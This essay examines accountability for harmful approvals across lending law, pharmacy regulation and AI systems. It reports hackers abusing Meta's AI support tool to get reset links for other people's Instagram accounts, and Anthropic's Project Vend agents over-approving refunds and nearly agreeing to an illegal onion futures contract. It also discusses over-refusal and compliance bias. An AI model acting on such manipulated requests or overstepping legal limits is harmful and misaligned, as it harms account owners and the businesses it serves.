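# Accountability for AI approvals that cause harm

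## Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

Banks, pharmacies, licensing offices and, increasingly, AI systems approve or refuse requests, and either decision can cause harm. Accountability for approvals concerns who should answer for the harm that follows an approval, and how. In spring 2026, hackers exploited an AI-assisted support tool that Meta ran for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask the tool to email them a link for resetting their password. The hackers asked for links to other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check that the address matched the one on file, so it sent the link to a stranger "rather than rejecting the request".

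The hijackings began around 17 April, according to a filing in Maine reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026). Meta found the flaw on 31 May and notified 20,225 people. That figure is an upper bound on the number of victims, because some people who received a link at an unfamiliar address may have been the real owners. Hackers reportedly took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora (SecurityWeek, *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*).

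Sending the link was a permissive decision, one that lets something happen, such as granting a loan, dispensing a drug, licensing an export or carrying out a request. The approver is whoever makes the decision, whether a person, a firm, an agency or an AI system. A wrongful approval is one that the rules, or the facts available at the time, did not support. A wrongful refusal is the denial of a request that the approver should have granted.

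Whether an approval is wrongful therefore depends on the grounds for it, not on the outcome. If a real owner asked the system to send a link to a new address and it did, nobody would be harmed, but the approval would be as wrongful as the one the hacker got, because the system would have no better reason to trust the owner. Conversely, some of a careful lender's loans will go bad even though none of them was wrongfully approved.

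It seems more sensible to treat the whole system, along with the company that put it together, as the approver than to treat each component as its own approver. If the components are judged separately, every one of them can work correctly while the approval is wrong. Meta said in its letter that the support tool itself "worked properly" and that the fault was in a separate piece of code. That may be accurate as engineering, but it makes no difference to the account owner.

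### The cost rule

An approver who never makes a wrongful approval will refuse a great many people, and one who never refuses wrongly will approve nearly everything. How sure an approver ought to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that an approval is wrong, in the sense that someone who knew all the facts would have refused. Let H be the harm of a wrong approval and B the benefit of a correct one. Approving then brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H, while refusing brings neither. The approver should approve if

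p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p < B / (B + H). Suppose the harm is fifty times the benefit, so that H = 50 and B = 1. The rule then allows approval only when p is below 1/51, or about 2%. At a p of 1%, a hundred approvals bring 99 units of benefit and 50 of harm. At 5% they bring 95 units of benefit and 250 of harm.

The calculation is easy once the inputs are known, but they are hard to determine. H and B often fall on different people, yet the rule adds them on one scale. B also has to include whatever a refused person suffers. For a patient who needs a treatment, that may be a great deal, and a larger B raises the threshold.

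The rule also omits a third option, checking before deciding. If a check reliably exposes a wrong approval and its burden is c, checking is better than approving at once whenever c is less than p × H. With H = 50 and p = 1%, the check is worth up to 0.5, half the benefit of a correct approval, even though the rule would already allow approval. With p = 5%, the rule alone would require refusal, and the check is worth up to 0.95 because it lets the approver accept the 95% of applicants who deserve it. Comparing two email addresses takes almost no effort, so almost no estimate of p or H could have justified omitting that step at Instagram.

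By the same rule, an approver's threshold implies how much weight it gives to harm. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints articles from late 2025 about internal Meta documents, according to which Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Setting B / (B + H) equal to 0.95 gives H = B/19, so the harm that a fraudulent advertiser does would count for one nineteenth as much as the benefit that an honest one brings.

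That reading is somewhat too simple, because a ban is a more severe step than rejecting a single ad, and Meta charges suspected fraudsters below the threshold higher rates to deter them. Its spokesman also said the documents "present a selective view". Still, it is hard to see how a calculation that fully counted defrauded users' losses could have produced a threshold of 95%.

### What each error leaves behind

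Lawyers call a decision against the applicant, such as a denied claim or loan, an adverse decision. People who receive one may not know whether it was wrongful, but they know it was made, have a reason to find out more, and usually have somebody to complain to. The OECD's *AI-Driven Insurance Claim Denials Lead to Harm and Lawsuits in the US* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, concerns insurers whose AI systems rapidly denied claims without human oversight. Patients appealed, some of the denials were overturned, and lawsuits followed. The entry also links the denials to patient deaths, so patients' ability to contest them made the denials visible but did not make them harmless.

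Wrongful approvals are less likely than wrongful refusals to produce a complaint. At Instagram, the person who made the request got what they wanted, and the harm fell on an account owner who had no part in the exchange. In other cases, the approval harms the person who requested it. An Australian regulator alleged that the bank Westpac's automated home-loan system approved unaffordable loans. A borrower who takes on such a loan has little reason to object on the day it is approved and may never see the approval as the cause of the trouble.

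Complaints alone would probably lead organisations to overlook wrongful approvals, but organisations also keep data on outcomes, which tend to miss wrongful refusals instead. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could use repayment records to see who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but it had no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, using the machine-learning term "label" for a recorded outcome. Their main example was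 bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only by releasing that defendant.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Take H = 50 and B = 1 again, and suppose that in every hundred applicants there are ten whom the officers refused and the AI system would approve. Approving those ten brings a gain of 10 if all of them would repay and a loss of 500 if all of them would default. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose method D'Amour explains, prove that without further assumptions the lender cannot use its past records to narrow this range, and that the range widens in proportion to the number of disputed cases. A randomized trial of two lending policies, one stricter than the other, narrows it somewhat, because each policy reveals some outcomes that the other would have hidden.

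Retraining can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model which learns only from accepted cases can end up as far from the right answer as its range of settings allows. Their proof uses an invented population, which can be read as loan applicants. All would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another, and the current model accepts only the 10%. Because every loan it makes is repaid, retraining on those loans pushes the model to its most extreme setting in favour of the type it already accepts. Data on all applicants would have led it to accept both types. The lender would have a default rate of zero while wrongly refusing 90% of applicants, and its data would contain no sign of the mistake.

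Lenders use "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, by reweighting or extrapolating from other cases, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. A weakness of this method is that it extrapolates from the people lenders chose to accept. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume the worst about refused applicants, within the limits the lender can place on their chance of repaying. In simulated lending, this did nearly as well as having every outcome. Ignoring the missing outcomes is riskier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants gave a systematically wrong picture of the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

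An organisation that learns about its mistakes from complaints will hear mostly about refusals, while one that learns from outcomes will see only its bad approvals. Which error it overlooks depends partly on which source it relies on and partly on who is harmed. As D'Amour notes, a default mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. A lender therefore has both the data and the motive to watch its approvals, and is more likely to overlook the good customers it turned away.

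Which error gets neglected seems to vary. A platform whose approvals hurt third parties is more likely to neglect wrongful approvals, because others bear the loss and any complaints are easy to ignore. One of the Meta documents, from 2023, put valid user reports of fraudulent messages at around 100,000 a week, and the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

### Three kinds of AI approver

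AI systems give approvals in at least three settings. In one, the system reviews applications against written criteria, as a clerk would. Meta's ad review is an example. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz submitted test ads that asked viewers whether they wanted to make 10% a week on their money, an annual rate of more than 14,000%. Meta has a policy against get-rich-quick promotions, but within 20 minutes the ads began to move from "In Review" to "Active", and they eventually reached more than 20,000 users. This was not a clean test of the automated review, because Horwitz bought the ads through agencies whose accounts someone at Meta had decided to protect by letting flagged ads keep running until a person has looked at them.

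A reviewer's criteria can also fail to cover harmful cases. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Under the definition above, approving an ad for fake tickets can still be wrongful if the available facts revealed the fraud, even if the policy's wording allowed the ad.

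The approver can also be an AI agent, a system that acts through tools, for example by changing records or moving money. An agent may authorize its own next step or another agent's actions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which one agent, Claudius, ran a small office shop and another, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Seymour Cash denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale.

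Anthropic does not report how many requests should have been approved, so the eight-to-one ratio alone does not show that the approvals were wrongful. In a clearer case, both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots and was a poor check on them. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful.

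The remaining setting is the ordinary chat model, where the approval is the answer itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that failures here differ in kind from those of agents. A user can read a bad answer and discard it, whereas the effects of a payment or deletion persist, and they note that an agent that goes ahead usually leaves no record of what information it lacked. This distinction holds for a user who wants a correct answer, but it is less convincing for one who wants instructions for hurting someone, because that user will keep the answer and act on it. The boundary between chat models and agents can also be unclear. Instagram's support tool looked like a chat model to its users, but it triggered password resets, so it counts as an agent here.

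Researchers who test AI systems use the term "over-refusal" when a system declines a request it should have met, such as a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. They use "harmful compliance" when a system produces harmful output in answer to a harmful request. Most safety tests that report an error rate for saying yes measure harmful compliance. "Over-compliance" is broader and covers any request that a system goes along with when it should have declined, questioned or checked it, whether or not the requester meant harm.

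Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a manager who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much. An agent that guesses and pays has over-complied, though nobody meant harm. (Their own term, "compliance bias", refers to the incentive that leads agents to do this.) The Instagram hackers did mean harm, but honest users also ask for a reset link to be sent to a particular email address. A test for harmful wording alone would flag neither the request nor the reply.

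### Three views of accountability

Some people would require approvers to write down their evidence and reasons for each approval, before or at the time they give it, so that others can examine them. Others would instead require stated reasons and a right of appeal for refusals, because a mistaken refusal harms the person refused but will not show up in the approver's own data. A third group would let approvers decide however they like and hold them liable for the harm that their approvals cause.

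## The case for written justification, as lending law makes it

The argument for making approvers justify their decisions in writing rests on what they know and what they stand to gain. A lender chooses what to ask an applicant and can compare the answers with the records of thousands of earlier borrowers. It also earns interest and fees when it approves a loan. If the loan goes wrong, the borrower or a regulator has to reconstruct the decision from outside, perhaps years later, and a lender that kept no record of its reasons can come up with better ones by then. Requiring the reasons in advance gives the work to the party that can do it most easily, and a lender that had good grounds loses little by writing them down.

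Borrowers know what they spend, but few have taken out enough mortgages to judge how a household on their income copes with one. Lenders have that experience. They can also find out what a borrower spends by insisting on bank statements, but a borrower cannot make them disclose their default rates.

An approval is wrongful because of its grounds, so a record of those grounds is the most direct evidence available. Outcomes are poorer evidence, and they come late. A lender has to pay for making an unsuitable loan only after the borrower has taken it on.

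### The Australian duties

Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 turns this view into a sequence of duties. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (Middleton, Gleeson and Lee, 2020) sets out the Act's text as of March 2013. A lender must first make reasonable inquiries about what the borrower wants from the loan (their "requirements and objectives") and about their financial situation. It must then take reasonable steps to verify the financial situation.

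The lender must use that information to assess whether the loan will be unsuitable. A loan is unsuitable if the borrower is likely to be unable to make the repayments without substantial hardship, or if the loan is unlikely to meet the borrower's requirements or objectives. The Act presumes substantial hardship if the borrower could repay only by selling their home. The lender must make the assessment no more than 90 days before entering the contract, or 120 days for a mortgage to buy a home.

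The borrower can ask for a free written copy of the assessment before signing or at any time in the next seven years. A lender faces a civil penalty if it makes the loan without the inquiries, the verification or the assessment, or if it withholds the copy. A separate section bans unsuitable loans, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison.

Under the Act, a loan's suitability depends on what the lender had reason to believe at the time, or would have had reason to believe if it had made proper inquiries. A loan does not become unsuitable because the borrower loses their job a year later, and failing to ask does not excuse the lender.

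All of this applies only when a lender approves a loan. Under notes in the Act, a lender that does not lend need not make the assessment or hand over a copy. A lender may also turn people down for reasons other than those the Act lists.

### What Westpac's system looked at

The Act does not specify how a lender should carry out the assessment. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces the Act, sued the bank Westpac in March 2017 to clarify this, and ASIC (2019) called the proceeding a "test case". It concerned 261,987 home loans that Westpac made between December 2011 and March 2015. An automated system had conditionally approved each loan without a credit officer assessing the application by hand, though staff later checked details such as the applicant's income and the property's value.

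Applicants filled in a form that asked for their monthly spending on groceries, childcare, insurance, holidays and so on. The system then applied more than 200 rules and either approved the application, declined it or referred it to a credit officer. Two of the rules mattered in court. One, the serviceability rule, calculated what the applicant would have left each month:

surplus = income − (loan repayments + other commitments + benchmark living expenses + buffer)

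The other commitments included rent, child support and existing debts, and the buffer allowed for rising interest rates. Westpac took the figure for living expenses from the Household Expenditure Measure, not from the applicant's form. This statistical benchmark adds median spending on absolute basics, such as groceries and utilities, to 25th-percentile spending on discretionary basics, such as restaurant meals. It excludes items such as overseas travel. Westpac's version varied with location and family type but not with income.

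The 70% ratio rule did use the living expenses declared on the form. If these came to more than 70% of the applicant's after-tax income, the system sent the application to a credit officer, regardless of the size of the loan.

An applicant could therefore pass both rules while declaring expenses that left too little for the repayments. Suppose a couple take home A$10,000 a month, declare living expenses of A$6,500, and want a loan that costs A$6,000 a month including the buffer. Their expenses are 65% of their income, so they pass the ratio rule. If the benchmark for their household is A$3,000, they have a surplus of A$1,000 under the serviceability rule. But their declared expenses would leave them A$2,500 short, and they would have to cut their spending by more than a third.

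### The settlement, the trial and the appeal

In 2018 ASIC and Westpac agreed on a penalty of A$35 million and asked the Federal Court to approve it. Perram (2018), in *Australian Securities & Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, refused because the two sides did not agree on what Westpac had done wrong. ASIC believed that a lender always had to take the borrower's declared expenses into account, which would have made all 261,987 loans unlawful. Westpac believed it had to do so only where that was rational, and accepted that it had gone wrong in 5,041 cases. Their draft declaration identified no loans and mentioned only the use of the benchmark, which was not a breach in itself.

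The 5,041 came from comparing the benchmark with the borrowers' forms. In 211,937 cases, about 80%, the borrower had declared less than the benchmark, so using the benchmark made the system more cautious. Of the 50,050 who declared more, 45,009 would have had the same result either way. The remaining 5,041 would have gone to a credit officer if the system had used their own figures. Neither side told the court what the officer would have decided, whether any of those loans was unsuitable, or why Westpac preferred the benchmark. The penalty worked out at about A$134 a loan on ASIC's view and A$6,900 on Westpac's, and the judge could not tell whether it was reasonable.

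The 80% figure is a point in Westpac's favour. The benchmark is lower than the median household's total spending, so it is hard to believe that four-fifths of the bank's borrowers lived on less. A lender that trusted the forms would have been less careful than Westpac.

The case went to trial in May 2019, a day after ASIC dropped its claims that particular loans were unsuitable. Perram (2019), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)*, described the remaining case as one about responsible lending laws "without any allegation of irresponsible lending", and dismissed it. The judge found that Westpac had considered the declared expenses through the ratio rule, and that the Act did not require it to consider them.

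Perram reasoned that the relevant figure is the least a borrower could live on, which their current spending does not show. In one of the judge's examples, a borrower takes home A$4,000 a month, spends A$1,600 of it, including A$200 on gym memberships, and wants a loan with monthly repayments of A$2,500. The borrower would be A$100 short each month, but cancelling the gym memberships would more than cover the gap. Similarly, someone who eats wagyu beef every day with the finest shiraz can switch to plainer food to pay for a house. Because other sections already penalised unsuitable loans, Perram saw no point in regulating how lenders assessed them, and wrote that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process".

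This argument is persuasive for wagyu but less so for other kinds of spending. On appeal, ASIC pointed to medical costs, school fees and support for elderly relatives, which a borrower may be unable to cut. A lender cannot tell which expenses a borrower could cut without examining them.

Middleton, who dissented in the 2020 appeal, thought Westpac could have used the benchmark if the bank had first compared it with the declared figure and looked further whenever the declared figure was higher. Going by the 2018 numbers, the bank would have had to look more closely at about one loan in five. Middleton also argued that rules about method were still needed despite the ban on unsuitable loans, because part of the damage is done once a borrower has entered such a loan.

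The other two judges dismissed the appeal. Gleeson held that a lender may choose which reasonable inquiries and checks to make and how to use the results, as long as it assesses whether the loan is unsuitable for the particular borrower. Westpac's formula used each applicant's own income, debts and proposed repayments, and Gleeson considered that enough.

Lee put more weight on the penalties, reasoning that a law that carries civil penalties ought to make clear what it requires. This one did not specify which information a bank had to use. ASIC had conceded that a lender need not use everything it collects, so the court would have had to decide for itself which information was mandatory. The maximum penalty was at least A$1.1 million per breach, which on ASIC's reading exposed Westpac to a theoretical total of more than A$280 billion. With penalties that large, it seems fair to expect Parliament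 to have specified what information lenders must use.

Gleeson also thought it speculative that an unsuitable loan could pass both of Westpac's rules. The 5,041 loans suggest that the risk was real, because they all passed both rules but would have been referred if the serviceability rule had used the borrowers' own figures. But a referral is not a finding that a loan is unsuitable, and ASIC had no example of an unsuitable loan because it had dropped its individual cases.

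ASIC's second complaint concerned 154,351 loans on which the borrower at first paid only interest. Westpac assessed these as if the borrower would repay principal over the whole term. For one borrower, this gave a monthly repayment of A$6,267, but the loan offer put repayments after the interest-only period at A$7,709. All three appeal judges accepted the method. They had some reason to, since A$6,267 was still more than the borrower would pay at first, but Westpac had not tested whether the borrower could afford the larger repayments later.

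After the appeal, an Australian lender still had to assess whether a particular borrower could repay a particular loan without substantial hardship, but it had wide freedom in how it did so. The court did not decide whether Westpac's inquiries had been reasonable, because ASIC had not alleged that they were unreasonable. The result disappointed anyone who wants approvers to show their grounds, because a bank could ask applicants what they spent and then leave the answer out of its calculation of what they could afford.

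### The bank statements at Money3

ASIC brought a case about lenders' inquiries against Money3, which finances used cars. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (No 3)*, McElwaine (2025) examined five loans that the company made between 2019 and 2021. The six borrowers were unemployed and lived on government payments or child support. Each loan provided A$8,000 for a car and about A$3,000 for fees and a warranty.

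Money3 collected 90 days of bank statements from applicants and instructed its analysts, in its own guidance, to use them to check expenses. The analysts looked through the statements for gambling, missed payments and other loans, but took living expenses from a standard table. Among the discrepancies McElwaine (2026) described in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Money3 Loans Pty Ltd (Penalty)* was that of a borrower who had declared A$1,840 a month including rent. Her bank records showed spending of between A$961 and A$1,152 a week, more than twice as much. The analyst entered A$200 a week plus A$50 for each dependant.

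The court found that Money3 had failed to make reasonable inquiries and take reasonable steps to verify the borrowers' finances. Westpac's victory did not help Money3, because that case concerned an automated system and no particular borrower. McElwaine stressed that reasonable inquiries need not be exhaustive. But Money3 already had the statements, and comparing them with the declared figure required only simple arithmetic.

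McElwaine also reasoned that a lender cannot consider which expenses a borrower might give up until it knows what the expenses are. This is very close to Middleton's dissent, except that it applies to the inquiries rather than the assessment that follows them. The difference may be small in practice, since somebody has to look at what the borrower spends either way, but it matters in law. A lender that has looked at the borrower's spending may then use its table, and Money3's failure to look did not invalidate its assessments. ASIC also failed to prove that any of the five loans was unsuitable.

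The judgment gave written records less support than might be expected. ASIC argued that the documents Money3 put forward as its assessment had to state the period the assessment covered as well as the conclusion on suitability. McElwaine disagreed, because the Act does not prescribe how a lender records its assessment, a lender may gather information by talking to the borrower, and the lender must supply a written copy only if the borrower asks for one. The Act therefore requires no particular document when a loan is approved, even though it looks like a model of documented justification.

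Lenders would be unwise to take much comfort from that. One of Money3's analysts testified that checking bank statements against the application was general practice. The judge relied on the notes in each borrower's file to determine how much had been checked, and found that the review of income and expenses had covered only defaults, gambling, dishonoured payments and other finance. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Responsible Lending In The Spotlight* (2025) concludes that credit officers should concisely record why the information they rely on is credible.

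In April 2026 the court set the penalty at A$1.55 million, or A$310,000 a loan. ASIC had asked for A$4 million, and Money3 had proposed no more than A$500,000, arguing in part that nobody had shown any loss. McElwaine treated the absence of proven loss as neutral because the duties to inquire and verify carry their own penalties. Money3 was therefore liable for approving loans without proper checks, even though ASIC had not proved that any of them should have been refused.

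The case gives little evidence of how common such failures were. Money3 made 11,801 loans of this type in 2019, and ASIC proved breaches in four from that year and one from 2021. The judge declined to call the failures systemic but noted that four different analysts had made the same basic mistake.

### More detailed rules in Europe and the United States

Legislators can be more specific about what an assessment must contain. The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It requires a lender to assess the borrower's ability to repay using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other circumstances, in proportion to the loan's size and risk. The lender must verify this information, with independent documents where necessary, and keep a record of the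 information and of its own procedures. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed.

The directive names expenses, so a lender in Westpac's position would find it harder to argue that it could ignore them, though it could still argue about how much weight they deserve. The lender must also keep records whether or not the borrower asks for a copy.

If a lender uses automated processing of personal data in the assessment, the borrower can ask for human intervention. That includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of the decision. Borrowers who were approved also have this right, but they are unlikely to use it when they got the loan they wanted. For wrongful approvals, the duty to keep records probably matters more.

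The American ability-to-repay rule, section 1026.43 in Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to most home mortgages. Before lending, a lender must determine reasonably and in good faith that the borrower can repay. It must consider at least eight factors:

- income or assets, apart from the home itself
- employment status, if the lender is relying on income from a job
- the monthly payment on the mortgage
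- the payment on any other loan taken out at the same time on the same home
- related costs such as property tax and insurance
- other debts, alimony and child support
- the ratio of debts to income, or the income left after debts
- credit history

The lender must verify the information it relies on using reasonably reliable third-party records, such as tax documents, payslips or bank statements, and keep evidence of its compliance for three years. It may decide how much weight to give each factor.

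Under the American rule, ASIC's complaint against Westpac about declared expenses would have been weaker, because groceries and other everyday living expenses are not among the eight factors. Its other complaint, about interest-only loans, would have been much stronger, because the rule requires the lender to use the repayments due after the interest-only period ends.

The rule also gives lenders more certainty if they make a "qualified mortgage". In its general form, this is a loan of no more than 30 years, with limited fees and no interest-only period, on which the lender has considered and verified the borrower's income and debts. The interest rate must also be within a set distance of a market benchmark. For most first mortgages, if the annual percentage rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark, the loan falls within a safe harbour, meaning the law conclusively presumes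 that the lender complied with the ability-to-repay rule. A borrower can still try to show that the loan did not meet the conditions, for instance because the lender never verified their income. If the loan did meet the conditions, the borrower cannot argue that the lender should have known they could not repay.

Higher-priced qualified mortgages get a weaker presumption, which the borrower can rebut by showing that the loan left too little to live on, counting any large regular expenses that the lender knew about. These rules largely meet Lee's concern that lenders should know their legal position, but they can also make the lender's knowledge of a particular borrower irrelevant. For example, a borrower whose lender knew about heavy medical bills could use them to challenge a higher-priced qualified mortgage, but not one in the safe harbour.

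## Dispensing controlled drugs when there are warning signs

When an American pharmacist receives a prescription for an opioid, a doctor has already approved the drug, but federal law holds both of them responsible. The rule is section 1306.04(a) in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*. It covers controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids and sedatives that the law restricts because people abuse them. A prescription for one is valid only if a practitioner issued it for "a legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription can be penalized, as can the person who issued it.

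A second approver is useful here. The doctor has examined the patient, but the pharmacist may know that the patient gets the same drug from two other doctors, or that this doctor prescribes the same pills to everyone. Some doctors run "pill mills", which sell prescriptions to people who abuse or resell the drugs, and in those cases the pharmacist is the only approver who might refuse.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers pharmacies to dispense controlled substances and can revoke their registration. It expects pharmacists to look for red flags, investigate any they find, and either resolve each one and record how they did so or refuse to fill the prescription. The regulation does not mention red flags or records. DEA developed these steps by deciding cases against individual pharmacies, relying on state pharmacy rules and expert testimony about what careful pharmacists do.

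### Where the steps come from

In *Holiday CVS, L.L.C.* (2012), an influential case about two CVS pharmacies in Sanford, Florida, DEA upheld a judge's three-part test. The government had to prove that the pharmacy dispensed a controlled substance, that a pharmacist had recognised or should have recognised a red flag by then, and that nobody had conclusively resolved the red flag before dispensing.

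In August 2010, one of the pharmacies filled prescriptions for 180 or 210 high-strength tablets of the opioid oxycodone for people from Kentucky and Tennessee. These customers paid cash and had seen a doctor in Fort Lauderdale, about 200 miles from Sanford. The government's expert, a pharmacy professor, testified that nothing could resolve this combination of red flags, not even calling the doctor, who might be working with the patients. The DEA agreed and revoked both pharmacies' registrations.

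The pharmacist in charge of the other store, Jessica Merrill, told investigators that she limited how many oxycodone prescriptions the store filled each day, to keep some in stock for her "real pain patients". Once the store reached the limit, staff told customers that it had run out. When an investigator suggested that some customers might be selling their pills, Merrill answered, "I know." But she said that she had no training in diagnosis and ought to be able to trust a licensed doctor. Her quota was a poor substitute for investigating, because the store filled prescriptions first come, first served and would have turned away a real pain patient who arrived after the limit was reached.

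The duty to record became prominent later. In a 2021 decision about a pharmacy called Gulf Med, DEA explained that a red flag does not prohibit a pharmacist from filling a prescription (quoted in Houck, 2025, *Prescribing Red Flags*). The pharmacist must address the concern and, if it can be resolved, record how.

DEA's *Neumann's Pharmacy, LLC; Decision and Order* (2025) gives more detail in the case of a small Louisiana pharmacy. The government's expert said that a pharmacist there had to speak to the prescriber or the patient about a warning sign, then note how it was resolved on the prescription, in the computer system or in a logbook before dispensing. "We document, or it doesn't happen," she testified. The pharmacy's expert thought it could be enough if the patient's file as a whole told "a clinically appropriate story".

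DEA objected that this would let pharmacists invent their reasons afterwards. The pharmacy's expert, for example, had justified one patient's drugs partly by assuming that the prescribing doctor was a neurosurgeon. Most of the disputed prescriptions came from another doctor, the father of the pharmacist, Laura Neumann. She had not testified to using the expert's reasoning either. A plausible explanation that somebody constructs from the file is weak evidence of why the pharmacist filled the prescription.

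### An early refill, with two possible records

Suppose a doctor prescribes a patient 120 oxycodone tablets, four a day for 30 days. The patient also takes alprazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, and carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant. On day 25, the patient brings in a new oxycodone prescription and asks to have it filled early. Most people would call this an early refill, though federal law does not allow refills of oxycodone.

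There are two red flags. The first is that the patient should still have 20 tablets on day 25, and may be taking too many or selling them. The second is the combination of an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant, known as a "trinity", which people who abuse drugs often seek. Opioids and benzodiazepines both slow breathing, so taking them together can kill.

The pharmacist asks what happened to the 20 tablets. The patient says that the doctor raised the dose to six a day on day 15, after a shoulder operation. That fits the count, because 15 days at four tablets and 10 days at six come to 120. The pharmacist then checks the state's database of controlled prescriptions, looks at the hospital's discharge letter and calls the doctor. Before dispensing, the pharmacist writes:

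> The prescription is five days early, and the patient has no tablets left. The patient says the dose went from 4 to 6 tablets a day on day 15, after shoulder surgery, and the tablet count matches. I saw the discharge letter and attached a copy. I checked the state database and found one prescriber and no other pharmacy. Dr A confirmed the surgery and new dose by phone. I asked Dr A about the patient taking all three drugs. Dr A has halved the alprazolam and will stop the carisoprodol in a week because of the sedation risk. I filled the prescription.

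An investigator would probably accept this record, because it covers both red flags and the investigator could check the letter, the database and the arithmetic without relying on the doctor's word. Another pharmacist might still think the combination too dangerous and refuse, but could see what this one had relied on. If the database had shown oxycodone from a second doctor, the surgery would not have explained it, and the pharmacist should have refused unless there was another explanation.

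The record "Early fill OK per Dr A" would be inadequate even if it were true, because it does not give the reason for the early fill or mention the combination. A pharmacist could have written the same words after calling a pill mill. Adding the details once an investigator asks would not help much, because DEA does not credit reasons that a pharmacist gives only afterwards.

An old record can also be inadequate. In 2015, Neumann asked about one patient's combination of an opioid and a benzodiazepine and noted the answer on the back of the prescriptions. She recorded nothing on the disputed prescriptions, which dated from 2020 to 2022. The government's expert accepted that a resolution could carry forward to later refills, but suggested that the pharmacist sign and date a note referring back to it.

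### The objection that red flags are not rules

Pharmacists complain that DEA has never put any of this into a regulation. In *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"*, Brushwood wrote in 2022 that pharmacists can learn what the agency expects only from reports of its cases against other pharmacists. He had testified for CVS in the Holiday case, and he called the duty to document "standardless" because DEA had not explained who must write the record, where, in how much detail, or how long to keep it. He also thought it wrong to infer from a missing note that nobody had resolved the red flag.

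CVS had weak grounds for this complaint in 2012, because DEA had already published decisions about drug cocktails and patients who travelled long distances, and its investigators had described these red flags to CVS officials at a meeting in December 2010. The complaint is stronger coming from a small pharmacy without a legal department. Lee, an Australian judge, had a similar worry about the penalties Westpac faced.

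A federal appeals court has since accepted much of the pharmacists' case. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit set aside the DEA order that had taken away Neumann's Pharmacy's registration. Willett (2026), in *Neumann's Pharmacy, L.L.C., versus Drug Enforcement Administration*, held that a pharmacist breaks section 1306.04(a) only by filling a prescription that the pharmacist knows was invalid when the doctor wrote it. DEA had not established that any of the prescriptions were invalid. For decades, it had also applied the rule to pharmacists who only had "reason to know" that a prescription was invalid.

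DEA had also relied on a neighbouring regulation, which requires pharmacists to act in the usual course of professional practice. It reasoned that Neumann had fallen below Louisiana's standard of care by failing to resolve red flags. Willett rejected this argument too, because it would turn ordinary negligence into a federal felony. The court sent the case back to DEA, which may still be able to revoke the registration on other grounds.

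The ruling applies directly only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA's Longstanding Interpretation of a Pharmacist's "Corresponding Responsibility"* (Hull and Palmer, 2026) points out that it conflicts with a 2008 Sixth Circuit decision that accepted "reason to know". In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, also treated a failure to take and document steps to resolve red flags as a breach of the duty. A pharmacist's legal position therefore depends on the state.

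The Fifth Circuit's reading of "knowingly" is hard to fault, but its effect on approvals is less attractive. Under its test, a pharmacist who fills a prescription without asking any questions does not break section 1306.04(a) if the prescription turns out to be valid, or if the pharmacist never learns that it was invalid. By contrast, the Australian lender Money3 was liable for failing to check, even though nobody proved that any of its loans was unsuitable.

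The test may even discourage pharmacists from asking questions, because what they learn could make filling the prescription a crime. Criminal law limits this incentive because it can treat "willful blindness" as knowledge, but only when someone believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. The court did not decide whether willful blindness would be enough here. Merrill's "I know" suggests that DEA could sometimes prove actual knowledge, but it would still have to prove that the prescriptions were invalid.

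### When the company withholds the evidence

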